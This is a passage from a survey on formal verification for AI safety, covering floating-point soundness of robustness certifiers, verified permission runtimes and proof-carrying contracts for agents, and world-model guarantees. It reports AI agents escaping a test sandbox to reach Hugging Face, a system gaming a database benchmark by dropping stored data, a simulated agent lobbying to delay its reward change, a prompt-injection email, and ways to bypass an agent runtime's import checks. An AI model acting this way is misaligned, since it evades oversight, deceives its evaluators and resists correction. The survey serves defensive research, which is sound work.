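The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates under the worst-case bound because its inputs are large relative to their certified radii. Rounding errors grow with the overall size of the input, while the Lε term depends on the radius. A CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as its certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

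Certificates still take only milliseconds, and calculating the spectral norms for CIFAR-10 takes about 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Other verifiers also account for the network's rounding, but doing so limits them more. The 32-bit mode of ERAN, a widely used verification toolkit, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks on which Murray compared the two verifiers.

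### The assumptions of the repaired certifier

Murray proved the theory in Coq, with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Coq's Print Assumptions command lists at most sixteen assumptions for any of the main results. Six are general axioms from Coq's library. The other ten introduce the spectral norm and state textbook properties of it, such as that the norm of A + B is at most the norm of A plus the norm of B. Defining the norm and proving its properties would remove these ten. They are a small risk compared with the others.

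The proofs use Coq 8.20.1, which has the recursion bug that lets someone prove a falsehood without any trace in Print Assumptions. Accidental use of the bug seems unlikely here, but rechecking the proofs in a corrected version would rule it out.

The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part gives the same results as the verified Dafny program on three networks, and audited the rest. But two of the three faults in the original certifier were ordinary programming mistakes, which a verified implementation is meant to prevent. Users can now choose between the Dafny program, which is verified but assumes real arithmetic, and the Python certifier, which is unverified but based on a theorem about floating-point arithmetic. Extracting a program from the Coq development would remove the need to choose, but users would have to trust the extraction.

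The theorem also assumes that the machine follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic with its default settings, which require a processor to keep extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow, a popular neural network library, replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray noticed this while testing individual operations, and ran the experiments with a simple single-threaded program instead. An appendix extends the theory to cover TensorFlow's behaviour, with very slightly larger error bounds, but this extension has no machine-checked proof.

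The Coq proof has a similar gap because it covers only addition from the first term to the last, while the textbook result covers every order. Neither covers processors that combine several operations into one step with their own rounding rules, as many AI chips do.

### When the weights come from a stranger

The experiments suggest that the danger depends mostly on who chose the weights. The assumption of real arithmetic is false for every network here, so the bound on the probability of failure is 1, as it was for the 8-bit adder. Even so, Murray found no harm from the assumption in the untampered networks at the radii people use. The evidence for this is the measured size of the rounding errors, which is not part of the real-arithmetic proof.

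An attacker can make the errors as large as necessary. The original certifier can't detect this, because L is the same and the margins are nearly the same in both versions of a network. Someone who certifies a network they trained is therefore in a much better position than someone who relies on a certificate to decide whether a downloaded network is safe. Testing the downloaded network on ordinary inputs isn't enough to rule out an attack, since Murray's altered networks passed such tests, and those of Szász and colleagues would pass them on any machine that doesn't trigger the hidden component.

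One option, which Jia and Rinard suggest, is to use integer networks, because integer addition gives the same answer in any order. Another is to fix the order of operations and the precision, and verify exactly that version. Szász and colleagues think practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. An operator would then have to keep the deployed system within those assumptions, which could mean verifying it again after changing the GPU or library.

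### How far this is from large language models

The largest network in Murray's experiments has about 4 million weights, while large language models have billions. Lipschitz-based certification has reached image networks with a billion parameters, though without accounting for rounding in the way Murray does.

The architecture of language models is a harder obstacle than their size. They rely on attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another, and a product of inputs has no fixed limit on its sensitivity. For example, increasing a number from 10 to 11 increases its square by 21, while increasing it from 1,000 to 1,001 increases its square by 2,001. Standard attention layers therefore have no Lipschitz constant, even in real arithmetic. Researchers have designed variants that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind language models,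 with certificates at radii comparable to those of image networks.

Language models also often run at lower precision, where rounding errors are larger. Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, even for these small networks. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, and Murray expects that modelling this would make certificates possible again.

Rounding can change a language model's output even without an attacker. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in its most predictable setting it always picks the token with the highest score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even in this setting, the same prompt can produce different text depending on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, although 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all the variation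 in accuracy. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to the software choosing its order of addition according to the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling at the time.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found that a token changes mainly when the margin between the two highest scores is small. A robustness certificate depends on the same margin. Recalculating only the final layer in 32 bits when the margin was small made the outputs agree more often, but the benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more.

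*TAO* (2025) presents a protocol for checking that a provider ran a network as promised. The protocol accepts any result within a calculated tolerance of the expected one instead of requiring exact agreement. It does not check whether the network is robust.

Even a perfect certifier for language models would need a useful property to certify. Robustness is a sensible requirement for an image classifier because a small change to the pixels should rarely change what the image shows. But adding the word "not" to an instruction is also a small change, and a language model that ignored it would meet the robustness requirement without following the instruction.

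## Machine-checked permission rules for AI agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or running a command. This software is ordinary code, so people can prove theorems about it without understanding the neural network. If the software refuses every action that breaks a rule, the rule holds however the model behaves.

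*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents a Coq development of 36 modules and 454 theorems about a runtime for AI agents. McCann works for Mashin, Inc., the company behind the runtime. The paper's central claim is that every action an agent takes passes a permission check first.

### Programs as trees of requests

In McCann's formal model, a program can only request actions, not perform them. There are 14 kinds of request, including calling a language model, sending a web request and starting another program. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's order, asks a language model to draft a reply and sends it. The formal model represents this program as a tree. Each request is a node with a branch for every possible answer, and each branch leads to the program's next request. A tree can be infinitely deep, because some agents never stop running.

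A wrapper then handles each request in the same way:

```
run four checks (trust, permission, phase, custom rules)
if all pass:  perform the action, then run three follow-up steps
otherwise:    loop forever
```

The follow-up steps include writing a log entry. The formal model represents a refusal as an infinite loop, because a program stuck in one never acts again.

### What the main theorem leaves out

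The safety predicate uses a flag that starts as false. Any check sets the flag to true, and a program may perform an action only while the flag is true. McCann proves in three lines that a program that acts before any check violates the predicate, which shows that the predicate does not accept every program.

According to the main theorem, every program satisfies the predicate when it runs inside the wrapper. The 213-line proof shows that each step respects the predicate and that the same argument applies to whatever comes next, so it covers even runs that never end.

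The theorem holds whatever the permission check decides, even if it approves every request. It also holds if the check refuses every request, which would make the agent useless, because a program that does nothing counts as safe. The theorem also holds for any code that carries out approved requests. If that code deleted a file when the approved request was to read it, the program would still satisfy the predicate.

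The predicate is also weaker than the central claim. A check sets the flag to true even when the answer is no, and nothing sets it back to false. A program that does the following therefore satisfies the predicate:

1. It asks for permission to delete a database.
2. It receives the answer no.
3. It deletes the database anyway and never asks for permission again.

McCann's wrapper prevents this because it loops forever after a refusal and repeats the checks for every request. The theorem doesn't establish that, so a reader has to learn it from the wrapper's definition. A stricter predicate would set the flag only when all the checks pass and clear it at the end of each request. The wrapper appears to satisfy this predicate too, so proving it should not be hard. A separate theorem about the runtime's decision procedure does establish that a refused request leads to no action.

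The number of theorems is a poor measure of how much is proved. For example, one theorem extends the guarantee to programs that supervise other programs, programs that supervise those supervisors, and so on. All of these programs have the same type in the formal model, so the proof just applies the main theorem again. McCann says this simplicity is deliberate, and counts 30 of the proofs as core results.

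### Actions that bypass the checks

McCann lists four things that users have to trust: Coq's kernel, two Coq libraries, a runtime that implements the formal model faithfully, and the absence of any effect outside the modelled requests. The last assumption would fail if the hardware had a fault or an attacker took over the machine.

The guarantee would also fail if a program could act directly. In the formal model this is impossible by definition, because the type of programs includes no way to act. Print Assumptions would therefore not list it as an assumption, as in the last version of the doubling proof. But Mashin's runtime uses the Erlang and Elixir virtual machine, on which any code can call any loaded function. Mashin's original safeguard inspected which modules a program imports.

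McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, explains why this inspection doesn't stop a hostile programmer. A program can join the strings "ht" and "tpc" while it runs and use the result to call Erlang's web client, `httpc`, without importing it. There are four other ways around the inspection, such as starting an external process.

The proposed remedy is to compile these programs to WebAssembly, where a program can call only the outside functions it declares as imports. Before running a program, the runtime compares its imports with an approved list and checks a signed certificate. If the WebAssembly engine works correctly and the approved functions are harmless, the program can't act directly, whatever its code contains.

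The proofs for this part are on paper, not in Coq. They rely on five trusted components: the engine, the approved list, the code of the approved functions, the certificate check and the code that handles requests. The certificate check covers only the functions' names, not what they do. In McCann's worked example, a program imports four functions, including `log`. If `log` wrote to a shared network drive, the program could send data out without making a request. For now, only code review guards against such mistakes.

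No compiler from Elixir to WebAssembly exists, so Elixir programs can't use the new method yet and are still checked by inspecting their imports. McCann also points out that a certified program can leak a secret by putting it in the address of an approved web request.

### An axiom that no real hash function satisfies

The runtime logs each agent's actions, and every entry contains a hash of the previous entry. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. If someone changes an old entry, its hash should no longer match the one stored in the next entry. To prove that this always exposes the change, McCann declares an axiom that different inputs always have different hashes.

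No hash function with a fixed output length can satisfy this axiom. There are 2²⁵⁷ inputs that are 257 bits long, but SHA-256 has only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so at least two of those inputs must have the same hash.

The axiom is consistent as long as the hash function is left unspecified, because a function that returns its whole input would satisfy it. ANSSI asks developers to provide this kind of trivial model. Like `add_exact`, the axiom is consistent but false of the real function. If a developer replaced the unspecified function with a definition of SHA-256, the axiom would contradict that definition.

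*Toychain* (Pîrlea, 2019) addresses this problem in a Coq proof about a blockchain, which is also a chain of records linked by hashes. The first version of the proof assumed that no two blocks share a hash. Pîrlea acknowledged that this assumption was false and that readers had to trust the developers not to have derived a contradiction from it. Removing it meant changing every proof, and one grew from 10 lines to 150. In the new version, if two blocks share a hash, all participants discard their chains and return to the first block.

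McCann's log needs a smaller repair. The theorem could state that anyone who changes an entry without breaking the chain has found two inputs with the same hash. That is true of SHA-256. McCann puts the chance of such a match below 2⁻¹²⁸, so the false axiom probably makes little practical difference.

A more realistic danger is that someone who can rewrite the whole log changes an entry and recalculates every later hash. McCann also proves that correct hashing always produces a valid chain, so the new log would be valid. To detect the change, an auditor would need a copy of the latest hash stored where the attacker can't reach it.

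### 70,000 random tests

To connect the proofs to the real system, McCann wrote a Coq specification of the runtime's decisions and translated it into a 148-line Elixir program. Random tests then compared this program with the runtime on seven properties, with 10,000 inputs for each.

On the 188th input, the specification allowed a request to run a command, but the runtime refused it. One part of the runtime called the necessary permission `compute.exec`, but the runtime's list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. Unit tests had missed the mismatch because each part worked as intended on its own. After McCann added the missing name, the tests found no further disagreements between the specification and the runtime. The bug had only made the runtime too strict, so an attacker could not have exploited it.

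Only one of the seven properties directly compares which requests the two programs allow, so the relevant number of tests is 10,000 rather than 70,000. If the programs disagreed on one random input in 3,300, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 10,000 tests would find no disagreement.

It may be possible to improve on random testing here by testing every combination of inputs. In the specification, a decision depends only on the kind of request, the program's trust level and which of eight capabilities the program has. With 14 kinds of request, that makes 14 × 2⁸ = 3,584 combinations for each trust level. Because decisions depend on so few inputs, the rules are also coarse. The specification allows a program that may send web requests to send anything to any address, so the rules can't prevent harms that depend on what an allowed action causes.

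McCann gives two accounts of what the tests covered. The section on testing describes a comparison with the production runtime, but the list of limitations says the comparison was with a reference interpreter, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the virtual machine). The missing permission was in the runtime's own list, so the tests must have used at least some of the production code.

The decision kernel has stronger assurance because McCann extracted it from Coq to OCaml and connected it to the runtime. But the extractor, the connection to OCaml, the virtual machine and the operating system have not been proved correct. The surrounding code must also pass the kernel the correct request and trust level, then enforce its decision.

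McCann is wrong to call this "the same evidentiary standard" that seL4's developers used for their published claims. The developers used an executable specification along the way, but those claims rest on a proof about the kernel's C code. Elsewhere in the paper, McCann describes seL4's tests as "an intermediate step toward full verification".

### Cedar's model and its production code

A closer comparison is Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for writing permission rules. A rule might let only managers approve invoices. According to AWS, developers write an executable model of each core component in Lean and prove properties of the model. They then write the production code separately in Rust, for speed, and compare it with the model by differential testing.

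The model is about a tenth the size of the production code and needs about 5 microseconds per test, according to Lean. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million random tests every night. Running the model on all of them therefore takes a little over eight minutes.

The proofs and the tests find different bugs. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports that differential testing had found 25 bugs and failed proof attempts had found 4 while the model was still in Dafny. Tests can catch mistakes in the Rust code that no proof about the model would reveal, but even when the model and the production code agree perfectly, a failed proof can show that a rule lacks a property its designers wanted.

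Random inputs may not resemble the requests users send. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes another Amazon permission engine, which its developers wrote in Dafny and compiled to Java. They compared it with the existing system on 10¹⁵ samples from production. This comparison is better evidence about everyday use than random testing, but real traffic may contain few of the strange requests an attacker would try.

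Cedar only decides whether the rules allow a request. The application has to call Cedar before every action, describe the request correctly and enforce the decision. For an AI agent, this is the same assumption that McCann makes about the runtime, and Cedar's proofs and tests don't establish that it holds.

### Requiring a proof for every action

People can state what must remain true and make an AI agent prove that each action keeps it true, instead of writing rules about which actions to permit. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) develop this idea in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* and illustrate it with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The family's contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate.

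Before the agent can act, a program called the Airlock works out the statement the agent has to prove. The agent supplies a proof in Lean, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The required statement is false, so the agent can't prove it. The same thing happens when a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to recognise the conflict of interest or the trick.

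Each tool, such as the one for booking hotels, comes with a model of what it can do. Write D(i, s, s′) if using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, and C(s′) if s′ satisfies the contract. The agent has to prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

The states s′ include those in the middle of the action, so a payment can't exceed the budget for even a moment. If the agent doesn't know the exact state s, the proof must cover every state consistent with what the agent can see. The proof must also allow for a stated number of updates to the world while the agent is writing it.

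If D allowed no outcome, the statement would be true but uninformative, like SP1's theorem about SLTI. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore also require a proof that at least one outcome is possible.

This guarantee covers the effects of actions, so it is stronger than McCann's, but it needs more assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues list seven. The table gives example failures for the travel contract.

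| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A kernel bug lets the agent prove that 2,100 is at most 2,000 |
| Each tool's model includes every state the tool can lead to | A failed booking adds a cancellation fee to the recorded spending, but the model omits this |
| The contract starts in an acceptable state, and the Airlock's own actions keep it acceptable | The Airlock starts work with 2,500 euros already committed |
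| The Airlock runs as specified | It checks a proof about one hotel and then books another |
| Its records describe the world correctly | A hotel charges a fee that no record shows |
| Meeting the contract is enough for the protection the parties want | The family wants to limit the cost of the whole trip, but the contract counts only hotels |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent's computer also has an open internet connection |

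Some clauses depend on judgement. The hotel ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which the parties agree on in advance. The contract treats the model's answers as correct. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But a hotel could write its description to impress the language model. The agent's proof that the rating is at least 7 would then be valid, but the family would still get a bad hotel.

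The guarantee also doesn't show that the agent will complete any tasks, since an Airlock that rejected every action could still keep the agent within the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues have a Lean version of their framework but have not yet tested how useful it is in practice. They recommend that future evaluations report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected actions.

Only the last assumption in the table restricts the agent itself, and it allows the others to be justified once for all agents. An agent that can act without going through the Airlock doesn't need a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss two other systems from 2026, FORGE and Alignment Contracts, which enforce written rules without asking the agent for proofs. These systems also can't constrain an agent that can act outside them. In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests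 because a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine with no network route, except to the company that hosts its language model if the contract allows that. Someone still has to configure the container or virtual machine correctly. A tester can easily check this by trying to reach the internet from inside it, but failed attempts rule out only the routes the tester tried.

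## Guarantees about what an AI system does in the world

A permission check can stop an AI agent from sending an email, but it doesn't establish whether a permitted email will do harm. To prove that an agent's actions are harmless, people need a mathematical description of what those actions cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several proposals for such proofs under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

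### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a service that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification limits the risk of a harmful use. An AI system has to show that a sequence stays within that limit. Without a world model, a specification can mention only the system's inputs and outputs, so it could require the output to be a valid DNA sequence but not that nobody falls ill because of it.

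Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
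| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. CompCert's proof would be at level 9, where a program can check the proof but people can't easily read all of it.

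The top level for world models suits only properties that don't depend on the world. For example, engineers could prove that a medical device never gives a dose above 10 milligrams, whatever happens around it. To prove that 10 milligrams is safe for the patient, they would need a model of the human body, which is a world model at a lower level.

### Proofs that start from physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had made a stronger claim in 2023, when they subtitled their paper *Provably Safe Systems* "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can.

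In the approach Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems and use the proofs about the devices to build proofs about the systems. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary code that they can verify. The products could include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

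Proofs of this kind would extend below the level of circuit designs, where the proofs about Silver and the networked light stop. But even perfect knowledge of physics would leave out facts that safety depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on how human cells happen to be built, which people have to learn by observation.

Some supporters also argue that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of every safety property a system has. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying a given set of axioms. Someone therefore first has to find axioms that are true of the device, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

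Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious than the subtitle suggests. They accept that there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees, and they want developers to keep testing their systems as well.

### How a world model differs from an axiomatised runtime

These proofs assume that the world model is accurate, just as a proof about a program with an axiomatised runtime assumes that the axioms describe the runtime accurately. The main difference is how easily people can check the assumption.

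| Question | A runtime, such as a garbage collector and a chip | The world, such as road traffic or the human body |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Engineers, who can often explain or change it | Nobody designed it as a whole |
| Does it have a written specification? | Usually, such as a processor manual | No. Traffic law states what drivers should do, not what they will do |
| Can people test it on demand? | Yes, from a starting state of their choice | Seldom. Many tests would be slow, unrepeatable or unethical |
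| Does it change? | Yes, with new versions, new drivers and wear | Yes, all the time, and usually without notice |
| Does the verified system alter it? | Mostly in ways the model describes, such as filling memory | Often in ways nobody has modelled, such as changing how people behave |

The two columns describe the ends of a range. Engineers built the power grid and have documents for most of it, but they can't cause a national blackout to test a model of it. A program can also alter its runtime in ways the model doesn't cover. For example, repeated reads can flip bits in neighbouring memory cells.

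Being able to test on demand makes a great practical difference. Rinard's script ran 8,200 tests of Axon's processor model in half an hour, but nobody can return a city to the same starting state for each of that many tests.

The last row of the table raises a difficulty that hardly arises for compilers. Suppose engineers use an accurate model of how people drive to prove a self-driving car safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them. If they do, releasing the car would make the model inaccurate.

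An AI system may also have a reason to change the people around it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and gets twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After the agent's sixth action, the people in the simulation change the reward to penalise petrol cars, unless the agent delays them by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and spending the savings on lobbying. When each round of lobbying delayed the change by two steps, the people never made it.

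Holtman removed the incentive by adding a reward term that compensates the agent for any change, and proved properties of the new design. The redesigned agent never lobbied in the simulation. A world model that treated the date of the change as fixed would have been accurate for this agent but not for the first one.

### The cost of an imperfect model

Suppose a verifier has proved that harm has a probability of at most ε in the world model. To say anything about the real world, we also need to know how far apart the two are. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to the same event. Harm is one such event, so if the distance is at most δ,

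P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. As with the bound for ordinary programs, a better proof would hardly lower it.

The real probability of harm may be much lower than the bound, since many of a model's errors are harmless. But the bound can't be lowered without more information about the errors. The world might match the model except that 1 per cent of all runs end in harm when the model predicts they end safely. The distance is then exactly 0.01, and the probability of harm is 0.010001, which equals the bound.

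Errors also accumulate over time. Suppose the model's prediction for each step is within one in 10,000 of the truth, whatever has happened so far. Over 1,000 steps, the model and the world then agree throughout with a probability of at least

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

Over the whole run, δ can therefore be as high as 9.5 per cent, and a proof with an ε of one in a million leaves the bound at about 9.5 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, the bound rises to 63 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same formula in a footnote as a simple way to allow for doubts about a model.

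They also suggest running a system only for a limited time before verifying it again. For a run of ten steps, δ is about 0.1 per cent. But a hundred such runs add up to about 10 per cent again, so shorter runs help only if people use the breaks to notice errors and correct the model.

Measuring such small errors takes a lot of data. If a tester could recognise every wrong prediction, 30,000 steps without one would be good evidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. To make δ as small as ε over 1,000 steps, the rate would have to be about one in a billion, and the tester would need about 3 billion steps without an error.

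### Mars landers, viruses and conservative models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues in effect that nobody will soon make δ small for the most serious threats. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

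Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what these proposals ask for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

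A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for much less, namely machines that can't make certain known pathogens. One passage in their paper does ask only for that. But their DNA service example would require a bound on the risk from any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that requirement.

Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñé, who works on a British research programme in this area, replied that the approach requires only a quantified bound. The formula above suggests that both are partly right. The bound need not be zero, and the verifier can prove ε, but δ has to come from observation. The sum is therefore an estimate, which is also how Dickson describes the models engineers use for bridges.

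Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be conservative rather than exact. A conservative model allows for everything that might happen and for some things that won't.

Suppose a warehouse robot needs one second to stop and travels one metre in that time. Its designers can't predict where workers will walk, but they assume that nobody moves faster than two metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within three metres, it will stop before it can touch anyone. The proof covers every path a worker might take, so the designers don't need to model what workers are thinking.

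With a conservative model, we can replace δ with the probability of an event the model rules out, such as a worker running. That probability may be far smaller than the error in any exact prediction. However, the robot will often stop for people who were about to turn away.

Ammann applies the idea to viruses. A laboratory could model how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the viral proteins can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It wouldn't catch someone using gene editing to insert a harmful sequence into a cell, another danger that Dickson mentions. Ammann accepts that the full plan, which includes a store of antibodies against possible threats, is too hard for now.

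Conservative models have therefore worked only in some settings. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-built models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, whose surroundings engineers know or can control fairly well. The idea is still a proposal for biology, and there is no detailed proposal for human minds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to build a conservative model of human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a message would include disastrous ones, so the verifier would have to reject every message. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do.

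Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models only once it was far more capable than people. AI agents have since written proofs about xv6 and CertiCoq. They also wrote Axon's processor model, and Rinard found its errors by running the processor. AI may well make a model of an epidemic easy to write too, but its errors will be much harder to find.

### A specification of the world is another model

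*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes an objection that doesn't depend on how complicated biology is. It distinguishes the model gap from a requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they have written down.

Proving a program correct in every situation that a formal specification of the world allows may not close the model gap, because the specification is also a model and may leave something out. Adding detail changes what is left out, but a proof inside the model can't show that nothing important is missing. Smith and Fetzer made much the same point earlier about ordinary programs.

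Krentsel and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as an 8-bit adder. Suppose the adder only has to return the remainder of x + y after division by 256, and its circuit follows the fixed rules of Boolean logic. A model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both gaps can be closed for this one property. Anyone who also cares about the adder's speed, power use or behaviour at high temperatures needs a larger model, which may have gaps of its own.

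Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but only for assumptions that somebody noticed and wrote down.

Their other reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, so the argument doesn't show that people could audit it.

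Both groups recommend monitoring the system after release. Krentsel and colleagues want developers to write a monitor for each important assumption they can observe, release new software to a few users first, and withdraw the software if an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues want a simple backup system to take over when observations disagree with the world model.

Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. A capable but poorly understood controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious one stands by. Before each step, a program checks whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next two steps. If not, the cautious controller takes over at once. Nobody has to prove that the capable controller is safe in the long run. In the warehouse, the check would only have to show that the robot could still stop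 in time.

The guarantee depends on the model, so a monitor is useful for checking whether the model still fits. If a monitor caught nine out of ten harmful model errors in time, a δ of one in a hundred would in effect become one in a thousand. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

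A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors based on the same documents as the software may leave out the same things. A backup controller can stop a robot, but it can't recall a virus that has already spread, so it has to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

Engineers already widely use runtime monitors and staged releases. It is unknown whether a backup could contain an AI system much more capable than itself, and neither group reports an experiment that tests this.

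### When a system searches for the model's errors

A model that is wrong in one case out of 10,000 may be good enough if cases arise by chance, but it may be useless if an AI system chooses them.

Suppose a system considers 100,000 plans, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful and still passing the verifier. The expected number of such plans is ten, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent. If the harmful plans also look the most profitable, because the model leaves out their true costs, the system will almost certainly choose one. The same weakness appeared when altered networks defeated a robustness certifier, though in that case a person searched for the errors.

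Krentsel and colleagues describe a real case in which an AI system had to make a database faster and reported about six times the original speed. The new program had stopped storing the data because the benchmark used predictable values, which it could regenerate from a single stored number. It passed every correctness test but would have lost any real user's data. There was no requirement to store arbitrary values and no realistic set of test values to prevent this.

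They interpret the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the same way. OpenAI's evaluators had assumed the test environment was isolated, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in one of its components and used it to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's systems. Such a flaw might have gone unnoticed for years if nothing had been searching for a way out.

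*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learns its own world model. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse, then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is fast and safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The route predicted to be better therefore takes the robot into the part of the warehouse where the model is least reliable. A value of δ measured in the main corridor gives no information about the shortcut.

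One remedy, called safe policy improvement, is to keep every model that fits the data and change the system's behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. Since the robot has hardly any data about the shortcut, some of the models that fit should include traffic there, so the robot would stay in the corridor. The method fails if all the models leave out the same danger. According to Delgrange, it works when the data have been collected in advance and the possible situations can be listed in a table, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to larger problems. Delgrange proposes that robots measure their models' reliability as they go and treat places like the shortcut as uncertified, but this is a research plan that hasn't been tested.

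Another remedy is to give the AI system less choice. If the system in the example above could pick from only 1,000 plans, the chance that any of them was harmful would be below 10 per cent. Ammann goes further and suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have almost no room to exploit an error. But many useful tasks, such as planning a delivery route, have more than one acceptable answer, and Ammann gives no example of a working system.

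### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport while a verified "gatekeeper" checked what it did. Nine teams received funding to work on quantitative guarantees for such uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

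In November 2025, Dalrymple announced in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer develop specialised AI systems, because ordinary ones were improving faster than expected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to general tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the nine teams could finish their projects.

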